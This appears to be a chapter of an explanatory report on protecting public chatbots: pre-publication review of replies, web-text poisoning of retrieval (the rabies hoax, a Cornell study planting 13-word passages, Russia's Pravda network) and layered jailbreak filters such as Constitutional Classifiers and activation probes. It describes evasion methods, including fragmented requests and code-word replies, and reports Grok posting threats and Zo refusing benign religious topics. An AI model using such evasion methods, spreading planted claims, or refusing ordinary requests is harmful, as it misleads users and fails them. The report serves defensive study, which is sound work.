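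Reviewing replies before publication can catch failures whatever their cause. According to a statement posted on Grok's account on 8 July 2025, xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It is unclear who wrote the statement, which CBS News attributed to xAI and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) attributed to Grok. PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and got no response. Whatever xAI introduced did not stop the threats and slanders of August 2026.

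The experience with Seymour Cash suggests that a separate model should do such a review, seeing only the draft reply and a fixed set of rules. A supervisor that discusses the case with the chatbot can be swayed by the same bad arguments, whereas the crowd can influence the separate model only through the draft reply. Without the thread, this model may miss a subtle slander, but it can still recognise a call for someone's assassination. The operator could have people check the few replies that the model flags as doubtful, though this would delay those replies.

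If bad replies are already appearing, the operator can pause public posting and leave private chat running, as xAI did. At least three hours passed between xAI noticing the problem and turning off the replies. An automatic pause could be faster. At the rate found in @GrokSet, the detector should flag about one reply in 1,000, so ten in 1,000 would be a clear warning. The operator would need to choose the threshold carefully, because a group that worked it out could trigger the pause on purpose and stop public replies for everyone else.

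## Can a group change a chatbot's answers by planting text on the web?

A group can change a chatbot's answers by publishing text that the chatbot later reads. In June 2026 this put a claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies into a search summary. Planted text is most likely to work on questions that few reliable pages answer. That pattern is central to a dispute about how much Russian propaganda has influenced chatbots.

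### Two routes into an answer

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval or through training. Retrieval can take hours or days, because a search engine only has to index the page and return it for a related question. The people who planted the text can check whether it worked by asking the chatbot that question. The effect normally ends when the page disappears or the operator blocks the site.

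Planted text takes longer to affect answers through training, because a developer must collect the page, train a new model and release it, which often takes months. The text may also be removed before training, since AI companies filter, clean and review their data first, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code for AI companies to collect. When the campaign started in January 2026, it was unclear how many owners would join or whether companies could easily remove the code.

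An effect on training is also hard to prove. Developers rarely publish their training data, and a model that has learned a false claim can't reliably identify the page it came from. Turning off web search rules out retrieval, but a model that still repeats the claim may have learned it from an article debunking it, or guessed. A convincing test would compare two models whose training data differ only in the planted pages, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

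### The rabies story

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum created in January 2026, post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The forum's moderator told Exame that hatred of generative AI was the only motive (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026). Exame put the forum's size at 34,000, while Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* gives 45,000 subscribers. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, August 2026) gives 46,000 but misnames the forum r/poison.

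One of the forum's favourite false stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* reports that members replied to one another as though it were true, and that one complained that Google's AI was treating the "tragedy" as satire. A later version added that Vance had bitten Trump and that Trump had died on 7 June.

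In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) reported on 25 June that the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting this story as fact. The answer came from Search Assist, a feature that writes short summaries from web pages. It cited an article dated 7 June on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about a rabies death in Ohio. If the 7 June date is genuine, the story took at most 18 days to appear in Search Assist.

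The evidence connecting the forum to the answer is good but incomplete. A Reddit post that Gray quotes and the WKNA49 article give the same date of death, and both mention Vance's bite giving "superpowers", so one was probably based on the other. But the article's author isn't publicly known. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, while Exame describes it as a fake local news site.

The wording of the question also mattered. A screenshot of the answer shows that the user asked when Trump died of rabies, which assumes that he did. Such a question leads a search engine towards pages that say he died, and reliable outlets had little reason to publish a denial before the hoax became news.

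Retrieval is a better explanation for the episode than poisoned training data, since DuckDuckGo says that Search Assist generates its answers from the pages it cites. The security specialist Teddy Ferdinand, quoted in Exame, similarly said that the model may have worked correctly on manipulated information. Several reports nonetheless call the episode data poisoning, a term that suggests the story had entered a model's training data. One is *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and the monitor warns readers not to treat its content as the OECD's official view.

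DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The company corrected the answer and planned further updates. Other systems were harder to fool. When Exame searched Google for "Dr. Poi Sonai", a character whose name is a pun on "poison AI", the AI summary described him as a fictional joke. Nobody has counted the forum's failed attempts, so the rabies answer shows that such a hoax can work, but not how often.

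### Advertising in a health forum

Companies have a financial reason to do the same thing more quietly. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were flooding the forum to influence AI search (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). An OECD monitor entry, *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, adds that marketing firms used AI agents to produce the posts. This entry, too, is an automated summary of press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

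A moderator described an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other accounts commented, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. The example shows how several accounts can make an advertisement look like a conversation, but it doesn't show that a chatbot ever repeated the advertisement.

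Reddit told Gray that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Those figures cover spam in general, so they don't show how much text aimed at chatbots gets through. The moderators' ban also stops genuine users from starting discussions about the same products.

### What 13 words can do

The best measurements come from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell study of deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict each search, but the agents often return to the same pages. In one set of 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, an agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all of them.

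The researchers asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. All three used Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that the system had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up again, their software changed only its search extract, not the live web, by adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business.

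The attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the page and then names the invented product in its report. If *E* is retrieval and *M* is a mention, then

Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*).

| System | Page retrieved, Pr(*E*) | Mention if retrieved, Pr(*M* \| *E*) | Mention in all reports, Pr(*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

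The 38–51% range highlighted in the paper's abstract applies only to reports for which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all reports the range is 22–37%, which is still a large effect for one sentence on one page.

Spreading the text across a whole forum raised the share of reports naming the product to 51% for STORM and 41% for Co-STORM, but the share fell slightly for OmniThink. OmniThink selects only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which may have filtered out some planted text. An attacker could respond by copying the likely wording of users' questions. Triedman told 404 Media that a short passage very similar to the question can have a particularly strong influence on a model's answer.

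Success also varied by topic. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suggest that models discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies more heavily. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen pages, probably because other sources dominated the results.

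After the trouble at r/biohackers, the researchers ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and similar substances. It retrieved the altered text for 99 questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in its reports on 46, or 10% of the 460. A reader who followed such a recommendation could end up buying an unknown substance.

These experiments may overestimate what a real commenter could achieve. The software put the planted sentence into the search extract, whereas a search engine might choose a different part of the page. The researchers also selected pages from the systems' own search records, and no moderator could delete the text. A separate test used full Reddit threads and added about 130 words at the end of three pages per topic. The agents still named the product in 18% to 31% of all reports. A real group might do better, because it could vote its comment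 towards the top of a thread.

The results also don't show how well the attack would work on leading commercial products. Zhang and colleagues did not attack these products, because that would have meant posting misleading text on the live web. They only counted the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but 0.4% from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although it could read pages that it doesn't cite.

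### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that mainly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this "LLM grooming".

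A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time. They identified the claim as disinformation in another 48% of answers, and 18% of answers were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

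Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They argued that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, which are subjects with few credible search results. In their tests, 5% of answers contained false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually to debunk them, according to Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

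The two teams asked different questions. NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims that the network had already spread, as Lawfare explains. Its 33% is therefore an estimate for questions about those claims, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them. Alyukov and colleagues combined some of NewsGuard's questions with others. One borrowed question, on whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda sites, according to their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

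The mix of questions can change the overall rate a great deal. Suppose chatbots repeat false claims in 40% of answers on obscure subjects and 2% on well-covered ones. If *w* is the share of obscure questions, the overall rate is

0.40*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*).

With these invented numbers, a test with 80% obscure questions would give a rate of 32.4%, and one with 10% would give 5.8%. The same chatbots could therefore produce results as far apart as the two studies'. Other differences may have contributed to the gap, since chatbots change over time and the teams may have judged answers differently.

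Riddle Russia, a publication on Russian affairs, argues convincingly that the findings are compatible, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Such a data void explains why a page reaches an answer, but doesn't rule out that a group planted the page. A group can also create a void by inventing an event, as r/poisonai did. But the network published about 3.6 million articles in a year, yet seems to have had little influence on well-covered subjects.

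Leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit describe creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate AI systems' sources, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the newsletter International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot*. This is some further evidence of intent. As relayed, the report describes the plan but not its effect on any chatbot.

Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that Pravda's articles entered the chatbots' training data, although NewsGuard's report refers to retrieved data. Alyukov and colleagues' tests can't show whether the articles were in the training data either, because every chatbot could answer with or without searching the web, as their *Additional methodological details* explain. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited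 on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing the network's sites. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so the articles could plausibly have reached training data this way, but the finding doesn't show that they changed a model.

### Choosing and checking sources

The simplest defence is to exclude sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Co-STORM then retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score may miss the value of first-hand experience. Forum pages came up most often for questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription, and customers may know more about this than is on official pages. Blocking these sites would also not have excluded the WKNA49 article.

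An operator could instead give user-written pages less weight. But if a newspaper report counts as 1 and a forum comment as 0.1, ten planted comments match the newspaper unless the system also caps the total for each forum. The Cornell tests did not cover weighting, so they don't show how much protection it would give or how many useful answers would be lost.

Requiring two independent sources would stop a claim that appears on only one page. It would also suppress a true story that only one newspaper had investigated, such as a mayor's sale of a park. Zhang and colleagues did not test this rule, which depends on how the software decides whether sources are independent. Pravda's 150 sites should not count as 150 independent sources when they republish the same material. The software must also check that each source supports the claim, since one of the two links in the rabies answer did not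 mention Trump.

Detecting duplicated text helps with the first problem. The system can count near-identical articles as one source without deleting them, so legitimate news agency reports stay available. But a group can avoid detection by having a model reword each copy, and a single planted comment has no duplicates to find. The Cornell team did not measure duplicate detection either.

The researchers did test whether planted text looks unusual. One common method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Planted passages had lower perplexity than genuine comments because they were more fluent, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to discard the genuine comments. Even with their scoring reversed, the three detectors rated a random planted passage as more suspicious than a genuine one only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with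 50% for guessing. The researchers calculated that having a language model check every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but they did not calculate how many planted passages the checks would catch.

Discounting new pages would have helped against the rabies story, which was less than three weeks old. But the same rule would delay a true report of a president's death, and it would not discount a new comment on an old thread unless the system dated each comment separately. Old pages can also mislead. Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The Cornell team did not track how retrieval changes as pages age.

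Showing sources doesn't reduce a chatbot's coverage, but it leaves the checking to the reader. Search Assist linked to its sources but still presented the hoax as fact. The links did help journalists trace the story. DFRLab found that chatbots cited Pravda sites without disclosing their ties to Russia, even when other sources in the same answer documented those ties. Neither case shows how often readers open the links or change their minds.

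A chatbot could also say how little evidence it has. One that was asked when Trump died of rabies could have replied that it found his death reported on one unfamiliar website and confirmed nowhere else. Chatbots could then still answer questions about little-reported subjects, and readers would know when a claim rested on a single page.

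## How much can filters on messages and replies stop?

Filters can stop most attempts to obtain one well-defined kind of forbidden material. When Anthropic added classifiers to a version of Claude in 2025, the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to 4.4%. Filters do much less against slander and planted falsehoods, because a lie about a mayor can use the same words as a true report. They also flag harmless messages, and on a busy chatbot these false alarms can far outnumber the correct ones.

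### Word lists and prepared answers

The simplest filter compares a message or reply with a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no computing power, but it examines only the letters, so it can't distinguish using a slur from asking about one. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes chatrooms of the early 2000s whose filters turned "embarrassing" into "embarr***ing", while users who wanted to swear replaced a few letters with symbols. Matching only whole words keeps "embarrassing" intact, but people can invent new spellings faster than an operator can list them.

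A prepared answer replaces the chatbot's own reply when a message touches on a listed topic. Tay had such answers for a few subjects. The operator knows what the chatbot will post, so a crowd can't turn the answer into abuse, but the chatbot also ignores everything else in the message. In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, filtered certain topics (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*), but it did not say whether these included political ones. The filter may be another reason XiaoIce caused less trouble than Tay.

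### What Zo would not discuss

Microsoft applied the same idea much more widely in Zo, Tay's successor. Zo refused to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. It rejected politics four times before the reporter asked it to choose a topic.

A writer for Quartz chatted with Zo occasionally for more than a year and found that it reacted to single words regardless of context. When the writer said "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" got the reply that Zo had no interest in discussing religion. Zo accepted a mention of church on Sunday but dismissed one of a bar mitzvah. If the user persisted, Zo left the conversation.

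These are one person's chats, so they don't show how often Zo failed its users. But the paired messages differ by only a few words, so it's fairly clear that Zo was reacting to subjects Microsoft had blocked because the people who attacked Tay favored them. The blocks hurt Muslim and Jewish teenagers who hadn't attacked anyone. Microsoft loosened some of the rules after Quartz asked about them.

The rules didn't always work, either. BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to comment on the death of Osama bin Laden, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

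Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, chose a narrower restriction. Its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with all users. The company's chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that 4chan users had organised several failed attempts to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku. Human approval protects only against lasting changes, so the company would still need a filter for abuse within a single chat.

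### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier can assess a whole sentence, so it can allow a child's complaint about religious bullying and still block an insult to a religion. It costs more than a word list because the operator must run another model on every message.

An input classifier checks a message before the chatbot answers. It can block a request before any computation is spent on a reply, but it has to predict the reply's content from the request. A user may disguise a request by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or writing it in code. An output classifier checks the reply itself, so it can catch forbidden material however the user obtained it. It might have caught the threats that Grok copied from users' profiles in August 2026, when the requests looked harmless. But it can miss a reply in code words, and it usually can't determine whether a plausible statement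 is true.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each kind of filter adds. The researchers tested several versions of Claude on prompts that people had written to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. The classifiers were also very strict and refused a great many harmless messages.

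### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a constitution, a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. Anthropic makes and uses them in five steps:

1. Staff write categories of harmful and harmless content. In the rules on chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining school chemistry is harmless.
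2. A model without safety training writes questions in all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, mixed with ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't block too much.
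5. When someone uses the chatbot, the input classifier checks the message. The output classifier then checks the unfinished reply after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

With synthetic examples, the company can cover a new subject by changing the rules and repeating the process. Because the checks run while the model writes, users can read the reply as it appears instead of waiting for a review at the end.

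The output classifier has to predict from part of a reply whether the whole will be harmful. Let *s*ₜ be its estimate after token *t*. During training, the researchers score it on

(1 − ω)*s*ₜ + ω max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first only the current estimate counts. Later the highest estimate so far counts, because in real use one high score is enough to end the reply. Training on the highest estimate from the start can be unstable, since each reply would teach the classifier only through a single token.

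### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

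Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as the unprotected model. The most successful reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points.

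The test showed that a very strict filter could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

An updated version for chemical weapons was far less restrictive. The researchers tried thousands of generated jailbreaks on Claude, and the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Computing costs rose by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant, so the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

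The narrow subject also helped keep refusals low. When the researchers used the improved method with rules on all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. An operator that also wants to block insults, slander and political abuse should therefore expect refusals above 0.38%, especially since people disagree about what counts as each.

Willison criticised the prototype's test for counting only universal jailbreaks, because a partial one would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because building a weapon takes many steps. If someone needs detailed help with ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting it for each, the chance of getting help with all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, and a group could look up the missing ones elsewhere. Willison's objection is stronger when the aim is public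 embarrassment, because a crowd then needs only one bad reply.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude protected by the chemical-weapons filter. Participants had to get Claude to answer eight questions in detail. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts and spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

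Anthropic didn't offer prizes until the third day, so the classifiers may have held for five days partly because people weren't trying as hard at first. But the challenge was also easier than a real attack, because participants got quick verdicts on their answers, as in the Gray Swan contest, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although it could normally fix weaknesses as they appeared.

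The challenge suggests that filters can make a successful method rare and slow to find. It also shows that a few hundred motivated people can find one within a week.

### Reading the message and reply together

Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments through a long, harmless text. They could also have the model answer in riddles or code words, which the output classifier missed because it checked replies without the questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both weaknesses with less computation.

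Such disguises make the model less useful to attackers, but by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that used fragments and disguised replies, it scored 32.3% and 49%. A group with time to experiment might therefore find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy less.

The researchers' main change was an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. A riddle about "food flavourings" is much easier to interpret when the classifier can see the request that defined the term. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

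To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a smaller classifier that examined all the traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one. The smaller classifier could be oversensitive without annoying users, because its alarms led to another check rather than a refusal. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

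### Checks on the model's internal activity

The next step was to use calculations that the chatbot performs anyway. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, which represent what it has read and written so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, the estimated probability of harm is

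σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For one 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or more than 20,000 times as many.

One unusual token can produce a false spike, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. Some replies also begin innocently and become harmful later, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the innocent beginning as harmful. To avoid this, the researchers gave the parts that look most harmful the most influence on training. They weighted each position in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ/τ), where *z*ₜ is the averaged score before conversion and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

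The best probe, a classifier that runs on the model's internal activity, let through about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 recorded during earlier attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless science questions. Live attackers would probably get more past the probe because they could adapt to it. Only an operator with access to the model's internal activity can use a probe, which normally rules out a shop that rents a model from another company.

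The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. For those conversations, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

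The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
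| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The evidence that the new system is more secure is weaker, because the last row is based on one flaw found in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the new system were no more secure than the older design, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in that many attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that the attempts were independent and equally skilled.

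Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% they measured for the older design themselves, which makes the improvement much smaller. The new system refused slightly more queries than the two intermediate systems.

### How hard the best filters are to break

Nobody in the paid tests found a universal jailbreak for the system with a probe. Experts working outside those tests found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, but only with considerable effort and help from automated tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

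AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but for some models they now take much longer to find. It reports that its experts needed 40 times as long to find biological misuse jailbreaks for one model as for another released six months earlier. Across several generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. A few hours of expert work is enough to deter most individuals, but in a community that shares prompts, only one member has to do that work, and only once.

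Other companies also use layers of checks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, then a second classifier that uses more computation to examine the conversations the first one selects. Selecting by subject makes it harder to hide an attack behind unusual wording, but sends many innocent biology questions to the second classifier.

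Strict filters still get in the way of ordinary users. In 2026 a reporter asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and a filter switched the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question later received a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company had knowingly accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An answer from a weaker model is at least better for the user than a refusal. An operator worried mainly about rude replies would have little reason to accept so many false positives.

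In June 2026, Anthropic assessed the same model, which is its own product, and judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

### Patching after the first success

Operators who use rapid patching assume that some attacks will succeed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much an operator could learn from one successful jailbreak. They had a language model write 1,000 variants for each type of attack, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful request. They trained an input classifier on these variants and on ordinary messages and set its threshold so that it would refuse no more messages than before.

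The tests covered six types of attack on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the classifier had learned from one example of each type, the success rate of attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that changed the method, such as by using a different code, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Generating more variants of the examples improved the defence substantially.

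The researchers also had a model write text patterns, a more flexible kind of word list. These worked well on familiar attacks, but their performance fell much more than the trained classifier's when the attack changed. OpenAI's 2023 defence against DAN prompts had a similar weakness, because a few typing errors could make the prompts work again.

This method suits attacks that spread through a crowd, because people who copy a prompt give the operator many chances to notice it. In the earlier example of 5,000 tries, someone published a working prompt after about 1,000, and the remaining 4,000 produced about 2,000 successes. Suppose the operator patches the weakness after 100 people have copied the prompt, about 50 of them successfully. If everyone else uses a new variation and the patch cuts their success rate to 1/15 of what it was, the other 3,900 tries produce about 130 more successes,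 for a total of about 180 instead of 2,000. If they copy the original style and the patch cuts the rate to 1/240 of what it was, the total is about 58.

But the patch comes too late to prevent the first screenshot. It also helps less against a small group that keeps its method private, because the operator may never spot an example. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could identify a successful jailbreak after the event, which is harder when the reply repeats a plausible slander than when it contains bomb-making instructions.

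The idea has since moved from experiments into companies' plans. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described combining real-time classifiers with offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards, and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness could change as both sides adapted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists rapid response as a separate safeguard, alongside classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty.

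### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages a day and 1 in 10,000 is abusive. That makes 1,000 abusive messages and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive messages raises 950 correct alarms. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless messages, it raises 49,995 false alarms, so only 1.9% of its 50,945 alarms are correct.

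In general, if π is the share of messages that are abusive, *r* the share of abuse that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)].

Catching more abuse would barely raise the share of correct alarms, which would be only 2% even if *r* were 100%. Reducing *f* would raise it far more, because *f* applies to nearly 10 million messages.

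A more expensive second check can do this. Suppose it examines only the flagged messages, confirms 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as abusive.

| | Cheap check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 63% |
| Abusive messages missed | 50 | 145 |

The second check handles only about 0.5% of the traffic, so if it costs 100 times as much per message as the cheap one, it raises the total cost by about half. At one minute per alarm, reading every alarm would take 106 people working eight-hour days with the cheap check alone, and three people with both checks.

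However, the system misses nearly three times as much abuse. The operator can catch some of this abuse by making the first check more sensitive and sending more messages to the second. The example also assumes that the second check usually corrects the first one's mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless messages, and the second wrongly confirms 10% of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain and only 15% of alarms are correct. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining a probe and a classifier because the two made different errors.

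Tests with few harmless messages can fail to show how many false alarms a filter would raise in use. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier that caught 94.8% of conversations about nuclear weapons in tests and flagged no harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). If such a test included 300 harmless conversations, zero false alarms would not rule out a false positive rate of nearly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate could mean almost 100,000 false alarms a day on the example chatbot.

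A filter with a high false positive rate can still be useful if its alarms lead to review instead of refusal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its replies, giving the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. The rating takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count abuse that both missed. Anthropic says it has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found.

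The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search for rare misuse after Anthropic left the filters off by mistake. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the human messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Knowing who wrote the messages removed far more false alarms than another filter easily could have, but an operator rarely knows this much about the public.

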